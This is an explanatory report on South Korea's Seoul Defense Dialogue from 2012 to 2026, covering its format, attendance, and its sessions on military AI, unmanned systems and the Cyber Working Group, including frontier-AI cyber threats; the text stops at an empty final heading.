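# The Seoul Defense Dialogue and its sessions on AI, unmanned systems and cyber security

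## How the Seoul Defense Dialogue works

The Seoul Defense Dialogue (SDD) is a security conference that South Korea's Ministry of National Defense has organised every year since 2012. It lasts three days, usually in September, and brings defence ministers, vice-ministers, officers and diplomats together with academics and think-tank researchers at a Seoul hotel. The Korean peninsula is always on the agenda, and the ministry adds other topics that concern governments that year, such as sea lanes, arms production, space, cyber attacks and, in recent editions, artificial intelligence. The ministry expected about 1,000 people at the 15th edition, from 7 to 9 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry to host Seoul Defense Dialogue next week* (2026).

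Responsible military AI means that armed forces develop and use AI within international law, with humans responsible for the results and safeguards against misuse and error. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits on that subject, separate from the Dialogue, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. South Korea's defense and foreign ministries co-hosted the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. In *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword* (2024), the defense ministry reported that officials from 90 countries attended. That year's Dialogue opened as the summit ended.

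### Why Seoul wanted its own forum

The first Dialogue met in November 2012, with delegations from 15 countries and two international organisations. Lee Jong-sup, who was defence minister a decade later, helped to plan it, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jong-seop*. Brookings' *Seoul Defense Dialogue*, an op-ed on the second edition by one of the organisers, explains the motive for holding it. As one guest among many at conferences run by others, such as the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, South Korea had little room to explain its position on North Korea. Northeast Asia also lacked a regional security forum like Southeast Asia's and had only the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which had stalled. A defence conference also gave Korean and Japanese officials somewhere to meet while relations between their governments were bad. The op-ed expresses one regret, that China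 had not attended.

The ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* lists the dialogue's official purposes as multilateral security cooperation in the Asia-Pacific and peace on the Korean peninsula. These are compatible with the op-ed's account, but the op-ed is a more useful guide to how the ministry behaves as a host.

In the same white paper, the ministry defines a Track 1 meeting as one between governments and a Track 1.5 meeting as one that also includes civilian groups and academics. It classes its own Dialogue as Track 1.5, along with the Shangri-La Dialogue and the Halifax forum in Canada. The first plenary session of 2022 is a fair example. Choi Kang, president of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a Seoul think tank, was to moderate. Yang's *10 Years of Seoul Security Dialogue* lists the planned panel as the Korean vice-minister, a senior Japanese defence official, and officials and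 experts from the United States, NATO and the European Union. Officials speak for their governments at such sessions but do not come to negotiate.

### Three days in October 2023

The 12th edition ran from 17 to 19 October 2023, and the Seoul Defense Dialogue's own timetable accounts for every hour of it.

Two specialist working groups met on Tuesday afternoon, the Space Security Working Group from 13:10 to 15:10 and the Cyber Working Group from 15:30 to 17:30. The ministry expected about 150 people from 37 countries at the space meeting and about 180 from 30 countries at the cyber meeting, according to Asia Economy's *Seoul Security Dialogue Held... 56 Countries Gather to Discuss Security Cooperation*. Heo Tae-keun, the deputy minister for policy, hosted the cyber meeting, and Swedish ambassador Daniel Wolvén was the keynote speaker, according to Daum's *Annual defense forum kicks off with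 space and cyber security talks* (2023).

The opening ceremony on Wednesday morning took 50 minutes and had four scheduled speakers: Defence Minister Shin Won-sik, the mayor of Seoul, the president's national security adviser, and Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general. Two 90-minute plenary sessions followed, one on the North Korean nuclear threat and, after lunch, one on the Indo-Pacific. At 15:20, delegates chose between a special session on maritime security and one on the defence industry. At 16:50, they chose between "AI in the Battlefield" and a session on the 70th anniversary of the Korean War armistice. Thursday had a third plenary, on regional and global cooperation, and a half-hour closing ceremony that finished at 11:30.

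A special session was only ten minutes shorter than a plenary. But special sessions ran in pairs, so anyone who wanted to hear about military AI in 2023 had to miss the armistice panel. Nothing else ran during a plenary. By 2025 the ministry had also made it a rule that ministers and vice-ministers would fill every plenary panel and civilian experts the special sessions, according to Asia Economy's *Seoul Defense Dialogue to Be Held September 8-10* (2025). The division had been less strict before, as the mixed panel of 2022 shows. The opening ceremony ranks above both formats. South Korea's prime minister gave the keynote in 2024, as Asia Economy's *Han Deok-su* (2024) reported, and in 2026, when President Lee Jae-myung also sent a video address, according to Financial News' *President Lee Jae-myung* (2026).

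Subjects can move from special sessions to plenaries. AI had a special session in 2023 and a plenary in 2025. Singapore's senior minister of state for defence, Zaqy Mohamad, spoke at that plenary, and Singapore's Ministry of Defence published his remarks as *Dialogue Essential to Drive Progress* (2025). Defence production was a special-session subject in 2023 and 2025, and a Singaporean minister of state discussed it in a plenary in 2026, as his ministry reported in *Partnerships Key to Strengthening Defence Supply Chain Resilience* (2026).

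When a subject moves to the plenary hall, ministers have to speak about it publicly before the whole conference, and their press offices at home can repeat what they say. The discussion may lose some detail, since a minister usually reads a text cleared in advance, while a researcher can argue. But the host ministry draws up the programme, so the move is good evidence of what it wants other governments to discuss.

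### Who sets the agenda and who comes

The ministry chooses the theme and announces it with the session titles a few days ahead. The titles follow the policy of the government in office. In 2021, under President Moon Jae-in, who wanted talks with the North, a plenary covered the "Korean Peninsula Peace Process and Arms Control", according to Yang's *Seoul Security Dialogue to be Held for Two Days*. In 2022, under the more hawkish Yoon Suk Yeol, the corresponding session was about "complete denuclearization", and in 2023 it was about an "escalated" nuclear threat.

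South Korea's Ministry of National Defense regularly and openly uses the Dialogue to build support for government policy. The *2018 Defense White Paper* says the 2017 edition helped to widen support for the government's policies toward North Korea. The *Defense White Paper 2022* says a new Indo-Pacific session that year was meant to raise interest in the government's Indo-Pacific Strategy. The strategy's slogan, "free, peaceful and prosperous", appeared in plenary titles in both 2023 and 2024. This record makes it plausible that the ministry did the same for military AI, but that claim needs its own evidence.

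The ministry invites other defence ministries. PANO's *Vietnamese defense delegation attends Seoul Defense Dialogue* (2024) records that a deputy minister led Vietnam's delegation that year at the ministry's invitation. Each invited government decides whom to send, and therefore how senior the panels are. Japan's defence minister attended in 2025. His successor, Shinjiro Koizumi, was expected to stay away in 2026 after Seoul criticised his visit to a war shrine in Tokyo, and *Vice Minister Ando's Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists a vice-minister as attending. For the working groups, the ministry also invites individual specialists. The invitation to Seoul Defense Dialogue's *11th Cyber Working Group* (2026), which welcomes "the world's leading cybersecurity experts", was on the website of Seoul National University's computer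 science department.

The host does not control what guests say once they are speaking. *Seoul security forum becomes stage for Philippine minister to slam China* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, used the forum in September 2026 to strongly criticise China over the South China Sea. The organisers were already familiar with Teodoro. *PH to push for strategic stability at Seoul Defense Dialogue* (Esguerra, 2025) says he was scheduled to take part in the previous year's opening plenary, on reducing geopolitical rivalry.

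### Side meetings and agreed texts

Much of the practical business happens outside the sessions. South Korea's defense ministry reports in its *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) that it held separate talks with 25 of the visiting countries in 2019. Some of these meetings serve mainly to maintain diplomatic relations. In October 2023 the Japanese and Korean vice-ministers spent about 40 minutes discussing North Korean missiles and cooperation with the United States, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-ROK Defense Vice-Ministerial Meeting* (2023). It was their governments' first meeting at that level in about a year. In 2022 officials from Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, NATO's four Asia-Pacific partners, met over breakfast, according to the Japanese ministry's *Breakfast Meeting with the Representatives of the Four Asia-Pacific Partners (AP4)* (2022). South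 Korea has also held regular meetings with the vice-ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations alongside the Dialogue since 2017.

Other meetings are about selling weapons. *Defense Minister Kim Yong Hyun meets with defense ministers* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, is an unusually open record of one year's meetings. Kim praised Korean submarine builders to Canada's minister, whose navy was looking for new boats. He discussed closer arms cooperation with Finland's minister, building on Finland's purchase of 96 Korean howitzers since 2017. He and Cameroon's minister discussed a national communications network at the first meeting between the two countries' defence ministers. The account does not mention military AI. In September 2026, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back also discussed arms cooperation with his Czech counterpart, according to The Korea Herald's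 *S. Korea, Czech Republic discuss defense cooperation* (2026).

Visiting delegations also meet with one another. The Vietnamese deputy minister met Lao, Cambodian and British counterparts in 2024, and the French embassy brought together the heads of NATO members' delegations, according to NATO (2024).

There is little record of the Dialogue adopting common documents. The 2015 edition adopted a "vision statement" on reviving multilateral defence cooperation. The ministry's white papers describe the 2019 to 2022 editions as discussions and report a "consensus" on peace in Korea in 2019, but mention no further text. The 2023 timetable included the half-hour closing ceremony but no time for drafting a document. This makes the forum's influence harder to measure than that of a REAIM summit, which produces a document and a list of the governments that endorsed it. Because the Dialogue produces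 only speeches, photographs and press releases, researchers have to trace support through what the guests did elsewhere.

### Attendance, and how the forum became "ministerial"

The Dialogue grew steadily until the pandemic, from 15 countries in 2012 to 53 in 2019. In September 2020 the ministry replaced the ninth edition with a special seminar held by video. The tenth, in 2021, combined small meetings in Seoul with video appearances by most foreign speakers. Full face-to-face sessions returned in 2022.

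| Dates | Theme | Attendance | Highest-ranking foreign guests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Video seminar | – | – | South Korea's Ministry of National Defense |
| 8–10 September 2021 | Borderless Security Crises and Multilateral Responses | 43 countries | UK foreign secretary (keynote by video) | South Korea's Ministry of National Defense; Yang |
| 6–8 September 2022 | Complex Security Threats: Fostering International Solidarity | 54 countries, 3 organisations | Dutch defence minister | South Korea's Ministry of National Defense; Yang |
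| 17–19 October 2023 | Cooperation and Solidarity for Freedom, Peace, and Prosperity | 56 countries, 2 organisations; about 800 people | Minister-level guests from Australia, Malaysia, Mongolia, Brunei and Fiji | Asia Economy |
| 10–12 September 2024 | International Cooperation Beyond Global Security Challenges | 70 countries and organisations; about 900 people | Defence ministers including those of Canada, Finland and Cameroon; chair of NATO's Military Committee | PANO; South Korea's Ministry of National Defense |
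| 8–10 September 2025 | Overcoming Geopolitical Challenges: Building Peace through Cooperation | 68 countries and organisations; over 1,000 people | Defence ministers of Japan, the Philippines, South Africa, Mongolia and Croatia | Asia Economy |
| 7–9 September 2026 | Toward a New Coexistence in the Age of Turbulence | 67 countries and organisations; about 1,000 people | Defence ministers of the Czech Republic, Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and Uganda | The Korea Times |

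The figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 are forecasts from just before the event. The last three country counts also include international organisations. Counted the same way, 2022 comes to 57 and 2023 to 58, so attendance jumped in 2024 and has been flat since. Asia Economy's English report wrongly names Shin Won-sik as the minister opening the 2025 edition; the minister was Ahn Gyu-back. Ahn was still in office for the 2026 edition, but Kang Shin-chul held the post by late October, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korean defense chief agrees to expand defense cooperation with Singapore, Vietnam* (2026).

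The founders planned a meeting of vice-ministers, and seven came to the first. The ministry still described the Dialogue as a forum for "vice minister-level" officials in its February 2023 white paper, although ministers had been attending for years. India's minister came in 2019, and in 2022 Kajsa Ollongren of the Netherlands was due to become the first European defence minister to give a keynote. The label "ministerial-level" (장관급) was in use by September 2026, when the Korean news agency Newspim put it in a headline about the ministry's announcement (박, 2026, *국방부, 7일부터 '장관급' 서울안보대화 개최…67개 국가·기구 참석*). The guest list had probably changed enough to justify the new label by October 2023, when the ministry expected five minister-level visitors. The label still slightly overstates the rank of the guests, since Newspim counted four visiting ministers and six vice-ministers in 2026, among participants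 from 67 countries and organisations.

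## The sessions on military AI and unmanned systems

The known programmes of the Dialogue from 2020 to 2026 include three sessions with AI in the title: a special session in 2023, and a plenary and a special session in 2025. No known title mentions drones or unmanned systems, although speakers discussed them in other sessions. The ministry announces its programmes in advance, but there is little public record of what the panellists said. The fullest record is the text of one guest's speech in 2025.

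### 2020 to 2022: new technology, but no AI session

The video seminar of September 2020 held one discussion a day. Technology came up on the second day, in a discussion titled "Non-traditional Security Threats: Implications for Defense", which covered cyber threats, infectious diseases and natural disasters, according to *Security Talks to Be Held Virtually Starting Tomorrow Due to COVID-19 Situation* (Yang, 2020). The other two discussions covered world order during the pandemic, with the American political scientist John Mearsheimer among the speakers, and the Korean peace process.

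Yang reported that in 2021 the ministry made climate change and space security major agenda items for the first time and scheduled a discussion of international cooperation for a secure cyberspace. AI was not yet one of the new subjects.

The 2022 edition came closer to these subjects. Yang lists sessions on hybrid warfare (the mixing of armed force with means such as cyber attacks and disinformation), peacekeeping, counterintelligence, the defence industry, and defence science and technology. If anyone discussed AI or drones that year, it was most likely in the science and technology session. Sixteen defence officials from governments including Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Canada, Ghana and Uganda were due to sit on panels across the conference, but the preview lists no speakers for that session, and no record of the talks is public.

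### 2023: "AI in the Battlefield"

The dialogue held a session on AI on the afternoon of 18 October 2023. Special Session 3, "AI in the Battlefield: Military Use, Control, and Ethical Responsibilities", ran for 80 minutes at the same time as the panel on the Korean War armistice.

"Military use" includes using software to sort surveillance footage, suggest targets or steer a vehicle. Control usually means what a person can do before and during an attack, such as questioning the software's recommendation or stopping the weapon. Responsibility means who answers for the attack afterwards. A commander who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds may be fully responsible for the strikes but have had little control over them.

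No record of the talks is public, so it is unknown how the panel dealt with such cases. The Seoul Defense Dialogue's timetable lists neither a moderator nor speakers, and the previews in Asia Economy and Daum say only that the session would cover the military use of AI. The ministry chose the session's title, most of which is about limits. This is fair evidence that the host wanted restraint discussed, but it doesn't show whether the panel agreed on anything.

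### 2024: the Dialogue after the summit

The next edition opened as the Seoul REAIM summit ended, but the available accounts of its main sessions do not mention AI. NATO reports that Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired its Military Committee, gave a keynote on partnerships and the war in Ukraine at the opening session, "Deterring War and Preserving Rules-Based International Order". A second plenary dealt with the Indo-Pacific. Japan's state minister of defence, Oniki, spoke there about regional threats and cooperation with like-minded countries, according to his ministry's *State Minister of Defense Oniki's Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (2024). The remaining theme was how to handle several security crises at once in an interconnected world, according to DTiNews' *Vietnam attends Seoul Defense Dialogue 2024* (2024).

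Prime Minister Han Duck-soo came closest to the subject. Asia Economy reported that he warned in his keynote of "cyberterrorism using technologies like deepfakes" and of propaganda spread through fake news. He was describing AI as a means of deception, which raises different questions from AI in weapons or command.

None of these accounts lists the special sessions of 2024, so one of those sessions may have dealt with military AI. A day or two earlier, the REAIM summit had held a plenary panel on what AI means for international peace and security and another on putting responsible military AI into practice, along with 34 small-group meetings, according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (2024). There would have been little need for a further panel, since it would have repeated much of this.

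### 2025: a plenary on AI, and Singapore's argument for rules

A year later AI became a plenary topic. The third plenary, on the afternoon of 9 September 2025, was called "Strengthening Future Security through Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emerging Technologies". Control and ethics were no longer in the title, which now presented AI as a means of strengthening security. Asia Economy's version of the ministry's announcement has "future security capabilities" instead of "future security", though the difference may only be a matter of translation.

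Singapore's Zaqy Mohamad spent most of his speech on rules. His ministry published the full text as *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad* (2025).

He said that geography used to define security, but cyber attacks on critical infrastructure are now common, and deepfakes and networks of automated accounts can manipulate public opinion and even influence elections. He also said that weaker or poorer forces can now do more damage on the battlefield, and gave Ukraine as an example. By his figures, Russia launched major strikes about once a month in 2022. By September 2025, with cheap one-way attack drones, it was launching one every eight days, and the latest had involved several hundred drones and missiles.

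Those figures imply that the rate of major strikes nearly quadrupled in three years. They are good evidence that cheap unmanned weapons have changed the pace of the war, but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI, since cheap, plentiful drones can fly to fixed coordinates without it. Like many speakers on this subject, Zaqy moved from unmanned weapons to AI without distinguishing them. The distinction matters for the rules he wanted, because a rule about human control over targeting software would not slow a mass attack by simple drones.

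His main claim was that "innovation has outpaced governance". He argued that without agreed limits, governments risk escalation and miscalculation. Since no country can set such limits alone, he said, governments have to develop a shared understanding of how armed forces should use new technology.

Zaqy wanted to build that understanding in existing institutions. Singapore had chaired a United Nations working group on the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025, where states discussed threats, how international law applies to cyberspace and confidence-building measures. In July 2025 the group adopted a final report by consensus and agreed on a permanent mechanism to succeed the group. On military AI, he pointed to REAIM, whose Seoul summit Singapore had co-hosted, and to the documents from its first two summits, the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action.

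He then argued that a region's approach to new technology has to fit its own circumstances, and described the work of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN had published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and a responsible AI roadmap in 2025. Its defence ministers had issued a joint statement on AI cooperation in 2025, their first on military AI. Singapore had helped set up an ASEAN defence centre for cyber security and information in 2023. Members use it to share technical data on malware, and its annual symposium had just brought together 300 people from 31 countries, including the United States and China.

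Zaqy's evidence that rules lag behind weapons is also evidence that the institutions he prefers are slow. The UN group took five years to produce a report and a permanent forum for more talks, and on his own figures, the strikes on Ukraine were becoming more frequent for most of that time. He argued that dialogue produces trust, without which governments will not cooperate, and did not claim that the institutions were fast. His argument is plausible for states that already want limits, but he offered no answer for a state at war that thinks it gains by ignoring them.

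He was brief and firm about responsibility, saying, "Autonomous does not mean unaccountable." AI may speed up the fighting, he said, but "humans must still own the consequences". This rules out the excuse that the machine decided. He did not say which human he meant, who could be the operator, the commander or the official who bought the system, or how much control that person must have had beforehand. A government could accept everything in the speech and still deploy a weapon that selects its own targets, provided that someone answered for the results.

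Neither the Korean announcement nor the account from Singapore's Ministry of Defence names the other panellists, and nothing public shows whether anyone disagreed with Zaqy. Besides rules, Singapore was interested in closer cooperation in defence technology, which Zaqy discussed on the sidelines with the Korean vice-minister, Lee Doo-hee.

The 2025 edition had a second session on AI the next day, with civilian experts on the panel, at the same time as a session on nuclear non-proliferation. According to Asia Economy, its subject was strategies for civil-military cooperation in the era of AI, to achieve "advanced defense". Civil-military cooperation probably meant getting technology from companies and universities into the armed forces, a problem the ministry was working on that autumn. The panelists' names and arguments are not public, but the subject is plainly closer to building military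 capability than to limiting it.

### 2026: AI as a threat and as an investment

President Lee Jae-myung was in France when the 2026 edition opened, and sent a video address that mentioned AI twice. He first listed current dangers: wars in several regions, a weakening nuclear non-proliferation regime, and rapid advances in technology, including AI, that were "creating new security threats that are difficult to predict". He said no country could deal with these dangers alone, so governments needed cooperation based on international norms and collective resilience as well as deterrence. He later promised that South Korea would expand cooperation in advanced technologies, including AI, and in peacekeeping, humanitarian aid and supply chains.

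The passages that Financial News published do not specify the unpredictable threats or the norms that would contain them, and they do not mention REAIM. The address commits the government to treating AI as a danger and to developing it with partners, but does not explain how to reconcile the two.

In the first plenary, on the joint design of a stable international order, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that competition between great powers had spread into technology, space and cyberspace, and that the question was now how to manage power rather than who had more of it. He proposed that states keep strong deterrence but exercise strategic restraint, because deterrence without restraint is also dangerous, according to 전 (2026), in *안규백 "혼돈은 위기이자 기회"…제15회 서울안보대화 개막*. This proposal could apply directly to military AI, but Ahn did not make that connection in the reported remarks.

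The best account of what delegates said about AI and unmanned systems that year comes from Kenya, which sent Patrick Mariru, its principal secretary for defence. According to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya Participates in Seoul Defence Dialogue 2026* (2026), the discussions "highlighted investment in artificial intelligence, cyber capabilities, space systems and unmanned platforms", along with technology transfer and the development of countries' own defence capabilities. The preceding passage covers the defence industry, including public-private partnerships, domestic production and a larger role for small firms. The account doesn't mention human control or the law of war.

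This is one delegation's summary, and Kenya stands to gain from technology transfer. The ministry in Nairobi issued it on 8 September, a day before the forum ended. It does not include the speakers' names or the session the remarks came from.

It is also unclear whether AI had its own session. The Korea Times describes the three plenaries as about international order and alliances. It gives the subjects of only two of the four special sessions: a new approach to peace on the Korean peninsula, and rifts and cooperation in the maritime order. Either of the other two could have been about AI. The Cyber Working Group, which discussed threats from frontier AI the day before the opening ceremony, is the only 2026 meeting that definitely had AI in its title.

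Some practical cooperation on military AI took place outside the Dialogue. In June 2026, during the first visit to South Korea by a Japanese defence minister for bilateral talks in 11 years, Ahn and Shinjiro Koizumi agreed that their countries would cooperate on developing AI and other advanced technologies for defence (Park, 2026, *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI*).

### From restraint towards capability

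The titles suggest a shift. The ministry asked about control and ethical responsibility in 2023 and about strengthening security through AI in 2025, and in 2026 a visiting delegation took notes on investment. But this apparent trend rests on a handful of titles and one press release, and the most detailed speech on record, Zaqy's, goes against it.

Another, less dramatic explanation is that by 2025 rules were also being discussed at REAIM and the UN, so the defence ministry could give more room to technology and industry at its own forum. By early November 2026, UN members had adopted a resolution on military AI from South Korea and the Netherlands for the third year running, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), on the Korean government's website. On this reading, South Korea had not given up on restraint but was leaving more of that work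 to other meetings.

The ministry's programme at home shows a clear interest in military AI capability. *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), published by South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, describes a review of defence AI that Ahn chaired with about 30 officials on 18 November 2025. The plans include an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders, an "AI policy staff" to support the minister, a steady supply of AI-enabled weapons, trials of crewed and uncrewed systems working together, and better access to defence data for private companies. Ahn argued that falling troop numbers made AI an essential part of military strength and "no longer optional". *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that his successor, Kang Shin-chul, opened a research centre at Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 12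 October 2026, the first of five planned. The Pangyo centre will train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect dangerous chemicals. The other centres will work on command and control with classified data, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), maritime logistics, and automated target recognition for the air force.

### Do the two aims fit together?

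The ministry has acted as though governing military AI and developing it are compatible. It co-hosted the Seoul REAIM summit, which The Korea Times (2024) described as a global forum for discussing how to govern military AI, and it has pursued its own AI programme. The idea of responsible military AI assumes that armed forces will use the technology. Commanders also have a self-interested reason to want safeguards, because software that misidentifies targets wastes ammunition and may hit friendly troops. Some of the projects raise few moral difficulties. A mine-clearing robot, for example, can set off a mine without anyone being killed. A government that builds these systems probably also has more influence over the rules than one that only comments on them, since it knows what is technically possible and has systems it could agree to give up.

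The ministry's plans for AI arguably conflict with human control. It wants AI because South Korea is short of soldiers, but human control requires soldiers to watch each system, check its recommendations and have time to refuse them. An army that buys AI to make up for missing people will be tempted to have each remaining person supervise more machines, which leaves less attention for each machine. The desire for speed also discourages checking, because a staff system that helps a commander decide faster loses some of its value if the commander stops to check everything. A country that wants to sell unmanned systems and share technology also has a commercial reason to avoid rules that would put off buyers.

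The conflict hardly arises for mine clearance or logistics, but it is real for target recognition and command software, and general statements about accountability do not resolve it. To judge those projects, an outsider would need to know who approves a target, how long that person has to decide, and how many systems the same person is watching. Neither the ministry's account of the November review nor the public record of the Dialogue includes this information. The 2023 panel on control and responsibility was the natural place to raise these questions, but its discussion is not public.

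## The Cyber Working Group and the threat from AI

The Cyber Working Group is the Dialogue's meeting for specialists in military cyber security. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense launched it at the third Dialogue, in 2014, and holds it on the afternoon before the opening ceremony. The ministry's *Defense White Paper 2022* argues that hostile acts in cyberspace cross borders and that no state can deal with them alone, so governments have to trust each other enough to cooperate. For example, an attack on a Korean defence network may pass through hijacked computers in several countries, and the Korean authorities cannot seize those machines without help.

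Between 20 and 30 countries take part in a typical year. Their officials describe the threats they see and explain their own policies and systems. In its 2020 white paper, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense set the larger goal of making the group a "major multilateral consultative body" for defence cyber cooperation that would strengthen members' skills and build trust among them.

### Two hours among specialists

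A deputy minister hosts the working group, and its panels include both officials and private experts. Unlike ministers in a plenary, these specialists can compare how they train staff or handle an intrusion. The discussion can become too technical for some of the audience to follow. In 2022, some participants complained that the material was too difficult, while others complained that it left out cryptography.

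The format still limits what delegates can do. If the 30 countries expected in 2023 shared the two hours equally, each would have four minutes, so most delegates must spend the meeting listening. Even with more time, few officials would describe their own networks' weak points to a room of 180 people. The contacts delegates make there are probably worth more to them than the presentations.

The 2026 meeting was the 11th by the ministry's count, although an annual meeting that began in 2014 would have reached its 13th. The ministry evidently left out the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. Its 2022 white paper records video meetings in both years, but Yang reported in 2022 that the group was resuming after three years. The numbering also implies that the group met in 2024 and 2025, though no theme or list of speakers has been found for those meetings or the two video meetings.

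### What the group discussed from 2022 to 2025

The 2022 meeting was the largest up to then, with 180 officials and private experts from 45 countries. Yoo and Lee (2023) give the fullest account in *Advancing Defense Cyber Security through the Development of International Multilateral Conferences*. Both teach in the hacking and security department of Far East University in South Korea, and their article reads like friendly advice to the organisers.

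They report that the group produced a joint working paper that year, but do not describe its contents. This makes the group one of the few parts of the Dialogue known to have written anything together. They also give the results of a 12-question survey emailed to participants. Of the 34 people who gave usable answers, about 90% thought the sessions well composed, and 73.5% favoured changes such as a two-day meeting held separately from the main conference. The sample is small and probably leans towards enthusiasts, but it suggests that many specialists would give up being near the ministers for more time. The ministry has not taken up the idea, since the 2023 and 2026 meetings each still had a two-hour slot within the Dialogue.

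Yoo and Lee also wanted a permanent secretariat, a fixed date and venue, and more non-governmental groups. They had studied a parallel cyber group run by the defence ministries of Southeast Asia and eight partner countries, and saw governments there trying to reduce threats to themselves more than to cooperate. Their most interesting recommendation was that such meetings discuss shared crime problems, such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), instead of military cyber capabilities. This is sound advice, because every country has ransomware victims and governments reveal little by discussing them, while they keep their offensive capabilities highly secret. Pawel Herczynski, an EU official, had similarly stressed the importance of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, at the 2019 Dialogue, according to EEAS's *Managing Director of the EU CSDP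 Discusses Cybersecurity at Seoul Defense Dialogue* (2019).

AI first appeared on the working group's agenda in October 2023. According to Daum, experts from South Korea, India, Lithuania and NATO were to discuss the risks and opportunities of the military use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. They were also to discuss how countries could cooperate against cyber threats arising from digital transformation. Heo Tae-keun, the host, planned to propose joint responses to cross-border threats, and the Swedish ambassador planned to explain his government's policies. No account of the discussion was found.

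That panel took place a day before the special session "AI in the Battlefield", and their subjects overlapped. In 2023 the cyber specialists were due to discuss how armed forces might use AI, but by 2026 their subject was how attackers might use it.

### Exercises and contacts between cyber commands

There is no sign that the working group has ever run an exercise. South Korea does its practical cyber cooperation elsewhere, mostly with the United States. The two countries' defence ministries set up a bilateral cyber group in 2014, the same year the multilateral working group was formed. In August 2022, three months after the bilateral group met, the two countries' cyber commands signed an agreement to share threat information and cooperate on operations and training. That October, South Korea joined the American-run exercise Cyber Flag for the first time.

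The bilateral group has also helped the Dialogue. At its May 2023 meeting, the two sides reviewed plans for a first exercise between their cyber commands, and South Korea asked for American help in making that October's working group a success, according to Asia Economy's *Regular Implementation of Korea-US Cyber Defense Exercises*. Smaller or newer partners may gain more from the working group than the United States does, because they have fewer bilateral channels.

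An exercise in November 2022 shows how hard it is to go further in a large group. South Korea ran it online for the Southeast Asian defence ministries and their partners. According to Yang's *Cybersecurity Exercise with First Simultaneous Participation of the US and China*, the South Korean ministry presented it as the first such training to include the United States, China and Russia together. The exercise was less impressive in Yoo and Lee's account. Thirty-three people from 14 countries formed small mixed teams and had four hours to work through simulated attacks, including ransomware at an aircraft maker and an intrusion into a military network. South Korea solved five of the 12 problems, more than anyone else. Japan and Russia only observed, and the United States in effect did the same, since it solved none. Countries with advanced cyber forces had little reason to show rivals their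 abilities.

### North Korea's place on the agenda

North Korea is South Korea's most persistent opponent in cyberspace. *South Korea's Integrated Cyber Defense Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls North Korean cyber activities a "core threat" to the South's security and economic stability, and also cites Chinese industrial espionage and growing Russian activity. Yet none of the working group's known themes mentions North Korea, and the ministry's announcements refer to "transnational" threats.

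Prime Minister Han Duck-soo raised the subject more directly in his 2024 keynote in the main hall. According to Asia Economy, he said that North Korea's cyber attacks and thefts of virtual assets paid for its nuclear programme and were "a real threat to global security". He promised to use South Korea's seat on the UN Security Council to promote discussion of cyber security. His argument gives distant governments a reason to care, because money stolen from a cryptocurrency exchange anywhere in the world can help pay for North Korean missiles aimed at Seoul.

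South Korea also has a narrower channel for discussing the North Korean cyber threat. In August 2022 its foreign ministry and the US State Department held the first meeting of a working group on the subject, according to a foreign ministry press release carried by PublicNow (2022). Officials responsible for policy on the North's nuclear programme led the group. The defence ministry therefore did not need to make North Korea the main subject of a meeting for 30 or more countries, some of which would have found it awkward. North Korean hackers may well have come up in the talks on "transnational" threats, but no published source confirms it.

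### The 2026 meeting on recent wars and frontier AI

The 11th meeting ran from 16:00 to 18:00 on 7 September 2026 in the Sapphire Hall of the Lotte Hotel, after the space group's session. Its two-part theme was the lessons of cyber operations in recent wars and the response to threats from frontier AI. The first part appears in the Korean title as an empirical analysis of military cyber operations.

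Won Chongdae, the deputy minister who hosted the meeting, explained its theme in an invitation that the Seoul Defense Dialogue issued in Korean and English. He gave two reasons. The first was that recent conflicts, including those in Ukraine and the Middle East, had shown "how cyber attacks and military operations interact". An army might, for example, disable its opponent's communications just before its troops advance. Won wrote that defence ministries needed a more sophisticated way of responding. His second reason was that the arrival of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, was turning cyber threats into "unprecedented national security challenges". The wording in the Korean version is a little milder and describes a new crisis at the level of national security. Won asked the participants to share what they knew and discuss a collective response.

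Only the invitation to the talks appears to be public, and it lists no speakers other than Won and no proposals. It is therefore unknown which operations the group analysed, or whether anyone offered evidence that AI had played a part in them. The theme does show that the ministry had moved away from the advice of 2023, since it chose military cyber operations, the subject Yoo and Lee thought governments would be least willing to discuss openly.

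Won's concern about frontier AI was widely shared by then. Much of cyber defence consists of repairing flaws in software before an attacker finds and uses them, and a model that finds flaws quickly shortens the time available. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would fundamentally change both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to SBS Star's *'Breached by AI Within Months'*. South Korea's National Security Office had already set up a joint team of technical experts in May to share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate rapid responses, as OECD's *South Korean Government Launches Joint Response Team for AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) records. On 22 May the country's financial regulator met banks' security chiefs to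 discuss the threats connected with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026). Armed forces face a particular risk because their weapons, drones and command systems also run on software, often stay in service for decades, and can be slow to update, with a ship at sea usually taking longer than a bank's systems.

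### Attackers with AI and armies with AI

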